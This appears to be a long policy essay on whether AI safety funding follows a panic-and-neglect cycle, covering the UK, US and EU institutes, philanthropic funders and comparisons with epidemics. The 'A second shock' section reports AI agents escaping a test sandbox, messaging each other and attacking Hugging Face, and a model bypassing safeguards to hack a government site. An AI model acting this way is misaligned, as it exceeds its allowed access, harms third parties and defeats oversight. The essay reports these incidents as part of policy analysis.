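The centre kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's head took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report.

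By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes Trump's preferred term for AI. The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that the centre would gain prominence and money. Both could happen, but Nixon's science advisers lost their posts despite their closeness to the President.

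### The EU AI Office and the international network

The European Commission founded its AI Office in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act took effect that August. Since August 2025 the act has required companies to document their general-purpose AI models and to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable ones. The AI Office oversees compliance. From August 2026 the Commission could demand information, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

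The European Commission planned a staff of more than 140 for the EU AI Office, paid from the EU budget. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027 or later. The delay shows that a law can be weakened while the body that enforces it survives, but national authorities are responsible for most of the postponed rules, so the office kept its main task.

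The international network of institutes is much weaker, since it has no power over companies and depends on its members for staff. Governments agreed to form it in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met that November in San Francisco. They run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 they removed "safety" from its name and called it a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

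### From a safety summit to an impact summit

At Seoul, the first summit after Bletchley, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. The emphasis changed in Paris in February 2025, when the French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, which Britain said did too little on national security. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI to more countries and people.

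Neglect only partly explains this change. Each summit's host chose its agenda, and France and India had wanted investment and wider access to AI all along. In the United States, a new government had different aims. Britain's Labour government renamed the institute seven months after taking office but kept the staff and most of the budget. Funding for the institutes therefore held up better than interest in safety at the summits, as Downs's account of lasting institutions would predict. The American centre is an exception. Its unpublished research and vacant directorship look more like the loss of vigilance that preceded COVID-19 in several countries.

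### A second shock

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

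These were warning shots in the sense used here. Unlike ChatGPT's release, they also fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because they were sudden and did some harm.

On 25 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the US House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. But in mid-September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Congress was about to go into recess and that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to keep members in Washington until they passed safeguards.

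The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". His administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. INPO's utilities also police themselves, but an insurer charges them more for bad grades and a regulator can shut a plant, and the accord has no equivalent of either.

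On 12 October the British government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They included wider use of AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, where two pilots had already helped to fix more than a thousand, according to WAM's report of the same title (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that ministers also planned to amend legislation on incident reporting.

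The Budget followed on 28 October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, that would raise its budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. A new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could become a counterpart to the NTSB if it publishes its findings.

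### Announcements and funded duties

By 1 December 2026, less than five months after the Hugging Face attack, the main responses stood as follows:

| Response | Legal status | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More funding for the UK institute | Ministers' decision | £120 million in the Budget |
| UK unit to investigate agent incidents | Ministers' decision | £40 million in the Budget |
| UK rules on reporting incidents | Planned amendments | None yet |
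| White House accord | Voluntary | None announced |
| US bill giving CAISSI $100 million a year | Not passed | None until Congress appropriates it |
| US bill for compulsory model reviews | Not passed | None |

Only the first two rows contain new public money, and both are British. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade association techUK, puts the total for the main AI security items at more than £415 million, of which the institute receives only 29%. Most of the rest will pay for cyber defence and protection against biological threats, which are useful precautions against AI but do not test models or make them safer. The institute's funding could also end abruptly if the next spending plan leaves it out.

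According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Republicans hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. It would authorise $100 million for the centre in each year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present level.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill for compulsory reviews on 10 November. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would have 30 days to examine a model before release and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed reviewer would let models through by default. The bill gives the reviews to the NSA rather than CAISSI, so Congress could strengthen oversight without securing the centre's future.

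State laws went further than federal ones, but legislators had passed the two main ones before the incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By November Lori Trahan, one of the proposal's sponsors, was redrafting her FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The second shock may have done more to protect existing state laws than to produce new ones.

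The November elections could change the federal response. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and one exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question doesn't separate fear of AI from anger about electricity and land. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on the safety of advanced models but considers their prospects uncertain because Trump can still veto them. It is too early to call the American response a failure. NASA opened almost a year after Sputnik, and Congress took more than two years to create the FAA after the Grand Canyon collision.

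### How secure the new bodies are

| Body | Legal duty | Secure income | Routine work | Organised support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Planned to 2029/30 | Model tests, research, grants | Industry and researchers |
| US centre (CAISSI) | None, bill pending | Yearly, with a low ceiling | Model tests, no longer published | Advocates, some AI companies, members of both parties |
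| EU AI Office | AI Act | EU budget | Supervising general-purpose models | Mixed, with strong industry pressure for lighter rules |
| International network | None | None of its own | Joint tests | Its member institutes |

The EU AI Office has the best legal protection, while the British institute's research record is stronger than its legal protection. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that Trump asked American companies in September 2026 to hold back new models from British testers. By 12 October, after talks with the companies and the American government, the institute was testing the latest models again. Its budget had not changed, but another country's president had interrupted its main routine task. The EU office can demand access by law, although a company might still delay or go to court.

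Unlike the American nuclear regulator, these bodies don't collect yearly fees from the companies they test. They depend on taxes, so they need supporters who will argue for their funding. The British institute has some influential supporters, including techUK, which asked for more money for it before the Budget.

The American centre also has broad support, despite its small budget. Two dozen organisations, including AI companies, signed a letter organised by ARI, an advocacy group, asking for more NIST funding. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) makes a similar request on behalf of members of Congress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. OpenAI has also asked for more resources. Companies may want a well-funded federal tester partly because they would rather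 deal with one government than with fifty states. So far this support has produced requests and bills, but the appropriation has not changed. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, might give the centre more persistent defenders.

These bodies are limited by recruitment as well as money, because they hire from the same small group of researchers as the companies and private donors. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low for an AI company. Its chief scientist went on to lead Resolution, a nonprofit whose $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is about twice the institute's yearly budget. The government lost someone who could judge a company's claims about its own model, though the scientist is still in the field and may do equally useful work at Resolution.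 A larger budget will help the institute replace such people only if civil service pay rules let it make competitive offers.

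## Philanthropic funders and whether they smooth or amplify the cycle

Private donors have put far more money into AI safety than governments have, and no legislature has to approve their grants. They can therefore keep funding work on a danger when politicians see no electoral benefit in addressing it, but they can also stop without anyone's approval. A donor who spends when others withdraw stabilises the field's total funding. If a donor's giving instead rises and falls with the same events as everyone else's, it makes both the boom and the bust larger. Which role a donor plays depends less on intentions than on whether the donor's fortune rises and falls with the field's other sources of money.

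### Biosecurity money during the government cuts

Coefficient Giving made $30 million of biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. This seems to have been stabilising, since governments were cutting their funding over the same period. But the increase of about $120 million from 2024 to 2026 is little more than 1% of the $9 billion the United States cut from global health aid in 2025.

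It also pays for different things. Coefficient's programme focuses on the most severe engineered pandemics. Its priorities are reusable respirators, buildings that resist the spread of germs, systems that detect unknown pathogens, and rapid development of medicines. A district laboratory in Uganda that lost its American grant would probably not qualify.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites the decline in government aid as one reason good giving opportunities were multiplying. It adds that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was eager to give faster, and that the AI boom seemed likely to produce new donors. Biosecurity therefore gained from a rise in technology fortunes that had little to do with epidemics or public interest in them. That independence helps biosecurity, but AI safety can't expect it from money that comes from AI.

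### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

A foundation can also stop funding a field it could easily afford to support. The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons policy, providing between a third and a half of the field's philanthropic money. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after making about $30 million in final grants. Outside evaluators had concluded that its main programme, which aimed to reduce the world's stock of weapons-usable material, had no clear path to its goal.

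Donor advisers later estimated that philanthropic funding for the field had fallen from about $50 million a year to about $30 million. The drop was roughly as large as MacArthur's own giving, so other donors as a group filled little of the gap. Russia invaded Ukraine about a year after the announcement, raising fears of nuclear war, but MacArthur did not return. Longview Philanthropy now runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but the field is still small. MacArthur's grantees at least had time to plan, unlike the next donor's.

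### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI, $30 million for biosecurity and other catastrophes, and $34 million for effective altruism. It expected to add another $25 million soon.

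In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before the company filed for bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Nobody appears to have published a total for the grants it failed to honor.

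FTX's new managers also tried to recover money that grantees had already received, so that it could go to the company's creditors. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, said it would give back $1.25 million. Grantees that had spent the money on salaries could not easily return it.

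Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism, but honoured its existing ones. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited the Future Fund's stranded grantees to apply, and it judged them by the same rising standard as everyone else. FTX was one reason for its caution. Another was that much of Moskovitz's fortune was in Meta, whose shares had lost about three quarters of their value since September 2021.

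To set the new standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders. They then checked how far down the list various budgets would reach. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* reports that about 40% of the funder's own past grants, by value, would clearly have passed, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions. The funder's best guess was that 55% would have passed overall. It still expected total spending to stay level or rise, because many good projects had lost their other funder.

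The calculation behind the budget explains how it could afford that. If capital *K* earns a real return *r* a year, a donor who wants it to last *n* years can spend

*K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

each year. With a return of 5%, that is about 8% of the starting capital for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. Open Philanthropy was spending so little of its capital on these areas that it could roughly double the amount before reaching the 20-year rate. Its capital could therefore have halved without forcing a cut.

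Open Philanthropy thus stabilised the field's total funding while making money harder to get for projects near the margin. Small grants were affected most. In 2023 EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* asked for $2.7 million to cover six months of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mainly for AI safety, and $1.7 million for a sister fund. Open Philanthropy matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund up to $3.5 million, and donors had used up the full match by December.

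FTX filed for bankruptcy 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI safety lost a major donor, for reasons unrelated to AI, just before ChatGPT drew public attention to the subject. When a field has few donors, its funding can collapse even while public alarm is growing.

### One couple's fortune

AI safety has depended on Moskovitz and Tuna ever since. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 funding that Manifund lists, and for 54% to 69% of what funders expect to commit in 2026, depending on the forecasts used. Some of that money comes from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Those donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. But Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of the latest main round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which otherwise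 depends on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Concentrated funding helps when the main donor is patient, as Open Philanthropy was in 2022. But its grantees are also exposed to one couple's preferences. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, including research on digital minds, although it could have afforded to continue. Coefficient's plans can also change quickly even when the couple's preferences do not. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because it might be better for staff to build new organisations for 2027 and 2028. Six months later, Coefficient expected to nearly triple its AI giving.

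Small funds can disappear because a few people move on, even when money is plentiful. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, in the middle of this boom, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017 (EA Funds). According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, larger funders had started making similar grants, and the fund's managers thought other work was more valuable. Unusual grants, such as those to individuals and companies, had also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too. Since 2023, Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund had sent its donors' money to these two funds (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*).

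### The surge of 2026

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution for alignment research is its largest for AI safety so far and more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The funder has also simplified approval, so a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved one $10 million grant, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation with the institute's founder.

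New pooled funds have opened as well. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to rank projects and lets each donor choose whose rankings to follow. When several donors want the same project, they split the cost. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from the major AI companies or their employees. In September the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years through a fund in Berlin.

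The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of these. By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report that Manifund cites. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts all approved grants, including those not yet paid. AI safety is only one part of its work.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares and is putting 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. That 5% was worth about $48 billion at a May valuation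 (Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*) and would be worth $75 billion at the November valuation. The board may add more shares if the company's value rises far enough above a confidential baseline, so the fund could grow faster than the share price.

None of these sums is reserved for AI safety. The founders can give to any cause, and Anthropic's fund is partly for people hurt by rapid technological change. The fund will not pay for political donations or lobbying.

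### Independence, judgement and hiring

Money from AI companies can fund criticism of them. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this arrangement makes independent scrutiny of AI depend on how investors value AI companies. A researcher paid by Anthropic's founders might also hesitate to recommend a rule that would halve the company's value, even if nobody asked them to hold back.

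Some donors have tried to reduce these conflicts. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures now also give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so Coefficient's advice on AI policy can't raise the value of its own holdings. These steps address funders' financial interests, but grantees may still worry about offending their funders.

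Few people decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they commit $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion in 2026, each is responsible for about $23 million to $63 million on average. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, acknowledged when the organization was still called Open Philanthropy that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending. He added that searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

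The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows what can happen when funding grows faster than the process for distributing it. The fund planned to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion and delay, and that some projects its evaluators had recommended did not get funded.

Funders disagree about what is scarcest, but either of the shortages they describe would take years to fix. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, doubts that more hours of evaluation would help much. He thinks funders need people with deep knowledge who notice important ideas that others have overlooked, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to acquire that knowledge. His successors at the new Transformative AI Fund think the field lacks organisations, because training programmes turn out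 researchers faster than founders create places for them to work.

Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, but some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. If the field hires for a boom that then ends, the newest recruits are likely to suffer most, as they did in physics and biomedicine.

### How share prices reach safety budgets

The direct route from a higher share price to research funding is slow. The higher price makes founders, employees and foundations richer, but many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. They then have to choose a cause, and a grantmaker has to find projects. A year or more may pass before a rise in the price pays for a new salary at a research group.

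Expectations affect giving much faster. Coefficient is already giving more because it expects new donors, and not only to AI safety. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities, most of them in global health, from $175 million to $1 billion, and called the increase a one-off surge. Berger has suggested that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A falling market could make funders reconsider such plans within weeks, before any founder had sold shares.

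*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much of this wealth might reach AI safety. In its central case, the money available each year jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when holders can sell, and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028 and does not catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has gone unspent. These figures rest on many guesses, and the starting figure of $0.22 billion for 2025 is less than half other estimates for that year. The model still shows that this funding is vulnerable, because all of the new money comes from two sources, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, and both depend on the market for AI companies.

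### If AI companies lost 80% of their value

Such a fall would be severe but has precedents, such as the Nasdaq index's 78% loss between March 2000 and October 2002. The table shows how the cautious estimate of 2026 commitments would change if AI companies lost 80% of their value at the start of 2027 and did not recover for several years. It assumes that half of the fortune behind Coefficient is tied to AI and that the rest falls by 20%, so the whole fortune halves. It also assumes that the OpenAI Foundation cuts its grants in line with OpenAI's value and that the other funders, whose exposure varies, halve theirs.

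| $ million a year | 2026 | After the fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 130 | 26 | −80% |
| Other funders | 329 | 164 | −50% |
| Total | 1,459 | 690 | −53% |

Funders would still commit more than they did in 2025. With a 2024 baseline of about $230 million and no adjustment for inflation, the retention share would be (690 − 230) ÷ (1,459 − 230), or 0.37, close to the share NASA had kept by 1975. An 80% fall in share prices would cut the budget by less than 80%, mainly because part of Coefficient's money comes from elsewhere.

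Multi-year grants would soften the fall further. If funders paid half of each commitment in the year they made it, 30% the next year and 20% the year after, then with about $500 million of commitments in 2025, payments would be $926 million in 2026, $883 million in 2027, $844 million in 2028 and $690 million in 2029. Commitments would halve at once, but payments would fall by only a quarter over three years. Organisations could shrink mostly by not replacing people who left, unless they had already hired for a larger budget.

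Coefficient might not need to cut as deeply as assumed in the table. If it could still double its spending before reaching the 20-year rate, as it could in early 2023, it could lose half its capital without cutting its spending. But its AI and biosecurity commitments have grown several times over since then, so it probably has much less room now, unless the couple's fortune has grown as fast.

The fall would reduce future giving more than existing budgets. At a fifth of the offer price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion. Giving away 5% of that a year would provide $1.1 billion for all causes, still about twice what AI safety received in 2025. A founder who had already sold shares and put the proceeds in a charitable fund would keep that money through the crash, while one who had held on to shares for a better price would lose most of their value.

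### Ways to soften a fall

Longer grants are the cheapest way to protect grantees from the funding cycle, and some funders already make them. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for three years. But such grants protect a grantee only if the donor can pay, and the Future Fund made promises to grantees that it couldn't keep. A donor can remove that doubt by paying the whole sum at the start or setting it aside in a separate account. The drawback is that money locked into a weak project can't go to a better one.

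Diversification would protect the donors themselves. A foundation that sells its AI shares soon after a listing and buys a broad range of assets gives up some possible gains for a steadier budget. It also has less reason to care how a new regulation affects one company. Founders may not want to sell quickly, because large sales can alarm other investors and reduce their own control. Selling early can also mean missing later gains, as it would have for a donor who sold Meta shares at the bottom of their 2022 fall, from which they more than recovered.

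Some people would reply that a donor to AI safety should keep the shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a foundation may do best to invest in companies whose activities it opposes, because it then has the most money when those activities are growing and its work is most needed. AI companies would presumably be worth most when AI was advancing fastest. If progress stalled, safety funding would fall, but it would also be less urgently needed.

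That argument works only as long as share prices rise and fall with the danger. AI companies could lose most of their value because interest rates rose or free models drove down prices, while their models kept improving. Internet use continued to grow after 2000 while investors in internet companies lost fortunes. Companies short of money might also cut their own safety teams first, which would increase the need for outside research just as its donors became poorer.

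## Where the comparison between epidemics and AI breaks down

Most writers who apply the panic-and-neglect cycle to AI have epidemics in mind. Epidemics end, but AI models stay in use and companies keep replacing them with more capable ones, so no one can say when the danger has passed. If neglect begins when an emergency ends, AI safety funding should last longer than epidemic funding. This is the best reason to doubt the comparison, but most of the other differences make neglect of AI safety more likely.

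### Other differences, and which way they cut

Epidemics cause alarm because people die, while the largest AI shock so far was a product that about 100 million people were using within two months. A shock can lead to prevention without a disaster. In 1985 scientists reported measurements showing a hole in the ozone layer, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. But nobody wanted a larger ozone hole, whereas an impressive AI model attracts investors and customers as well as worried officials, so much of the money that follows goes into building the next model.

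AI companies and their shareholders profit from AI progress and also pay for much of the research into its dangers. Vaccine makers gain from fear of epidemics, but they don't make the viruses. AI safety can therefore get funding in years without a shock, but that funding may disappear when share prices fall, and the donors have an interest in which risks researchers study.

When AI causes harm, companies can also sell more AI as the remedy. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt advanced AI development, imagine a terrorist using an AI model to make a biological weapon. The companies might reply that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence, and they could be right.

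The need for prevention may also grow faster in AI than in public health. A country needs roughly as many masks for the next epidemic as for the last, whereas each new generation of AI models may need different tests and safeguards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the work needed grows by 25% a year. A field that kept its whole boom after inflation would have a retention share of 1, but after four years its budget would cover only 41% as much of the need as before (1 ÷ 1.25⁴). The need could shrink if researchers found a lasting solution or AI did more of the safety work itself. Still, a steady budget is weaker evidence against neglect in AI than in public health.

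### A toy model of repeated shocks

A toy model shows how much the timing of shocks could matter. Suppose that each shock adds an amount of public attention *J*, and that attention halves every two years. If shocks come *T* years apart, the fraction of attention left when the next one arrives is *d* = 2^(−*T*/2). Each peak consists of the new *J* plus what remains of all the earlier ones, *J* + *Jd* + *Jd*² and so on. After many shocks, attention therefore moves between

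a peak of *J* ÷ (1 − *d*) and a low point of *Jd* ÷ (1 − *d*).

With shocks every ten years, *d* is 1/32, and attention peaks near 1.03*J* and falls to 0.03*J* before the next shock. With shocks every six months, *d* is about 0.84, and attention settles between about 5.3*J* and 6.3*J*. Twenty times as many shocks raise average attention twentyfold, but they raise the low point about 160-fold. The low point matters most for a budget, because that is when a legislature can most easily cut a programme.

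Real epidemics come more often than once every ten years. SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and COVID-19 began a little under six years apart on average, which gives a low point of about 0.16*J*, still low enough for neglect.

The two-year half-life for attention is a guess. Donor money for epidemics lost 65% of its gain in the two years after the Ebola peak, which implies a half-life of about 1.3 years. At that rate, shocks every six months would hold attention between 3.3*J* and 4.3*J*, so the result doesn't depend on the exact half-life. With a two-year half-life, attention would take two years to reach half its eventual level and four years to reach three quarters.

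### When later shocks count for less

The model assumes that the tenth shock impresses people as much as the first. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted in a reader's comment on Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, thinks this unlikely. His example is Sydney, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself when it threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. Microsoft adjusted the software, and later misbehaviour was no longer news. Branwen argues that people decide for themselves whether an event was a warning shot, and that a near miss can equally persuade them there was never much danger.

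Yudkowsky and Soares call a similar pattern the Lemoine effect, after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. An early claim seems absurd, and by the time stronger evidence appears, people already see the subject as old news. Aviation had the same problem before the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, when the FAA left a helicopter route there unchanged despite dozens of near misses.

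Habituation changes the model's result a great deal. The table keeps the six-month interval and the two-year half-life, but lets each shock add less attention than the one before:

| Attention from each new shock | Highest level in the first ten years | Level just after the shock at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 6.1*J* | 6.1*J* |
| 5% less than the last | 3.9*J* | 2.9*J* |
| 20% less than the last | 2.3*J* | 0.4*J* |

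In the last row, attention peaks after two years and then declines, although the shocks keep coming. With any steady percentage loss, attention eventually approaches zero, so neglect can set in while the danger is still growing.

Backlash could remove the effect faster. If every second shock turned as many people against safety measures as the previous one had won over, attention would swing between about +0.5*J* and −0.5*J*. A negative value means politicians gain by attacking the programme, as some did with public health after COVID-19. But more capable AI could cause more harm, and later shocks could then have larger effects.

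The size of a shock probably depends on how many people feel it. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but drew little lasting attention outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached only its billing systems, but the company shut down the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. Frequent AI incidents that only specialists notice may raise safety budgets less than a single incident that causes petrol shortages.

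### What governments learned from COVID-19

Some AI researchers hope that gradual progress will give governments time to adapt. People could learn from the failures of weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. Victoria Krakovna (2020) tested that hope against the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She counted progress as gradual if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

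Krakovna argued that governments had all of these opportunities with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. They had experience of SARS but did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than influenza. She concluded that gradual AI progress might not be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved.

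Critics replied that governments took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough if they have years to respond to AI. They also pointed out that a developer can decline to release a dangerous model, whereas nobody can stop every new disease from appearing. Another objection was that COVID-19 spread suddenly while people were paying no attention, so it resembled a leap in AI more than gradual progress. Krakovna answered that several recent epidemics had already served as warnings.

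Krakovna's argument is strongest for countries without recent experience of a serious outbreak. Taiwan and South Korea, which had reformed after SARS and MERS, reacted much faster than most Western governments. In a later review of her essay, Krakovna wrote that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles an old one.

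That last condition is a serious limitation. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) doubted that a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would prepare humanity for something worse, because reactions to warning shots tend to be too specific. Advocates of biosecurity still cite the 1918 influenza pandemic, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Singapore's preparations after SARS were too specific even for another coronavirus, since they overlooked crowded dormitories.

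For AI, Beckstead's argument implies that a hacking incident will mainly produce better defences against hacking. Research on whether models deceive their developers would gain less, even if deception is the greater danger in the long run. But reactions to a shock are not always so narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. This fits Kingdon's view that a shock helps whoever has a plan ready.

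### Gain-of-function research as a test

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) asked why COVID-19 had not led to a ban on risky gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. This research should be easier to restrict than AI because few scientists do it, governments fund much of it, and the pandemic may have begun with a laboratory accident. AI research has enormous commercial support, and its worst dangers are harder to picture. If governments could not ban risky virus research after millions of deaths, Soares saw little reason to expect a warning shot to make them control AI.

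His premise needs some qualification. Virologists quoted in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) said that the existing American reviews were slow and restrictive, and that changing rules had delayed even lower-risk studies before COVID-19. The government had also paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and later lifted the pause. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions, but by September the White House had missed its deadline for the detailed policy (Reason, 2025). Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, saw no practical reason for the delay. So COVID-19 did affect policy, though slowly and after a change of government.

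The logic is also open to question. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is only one example. Another commenter offered the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a success that was probably harder than banning a few experiments. But both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and could pressure them. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That makes most successful bans poor precedents for AI.

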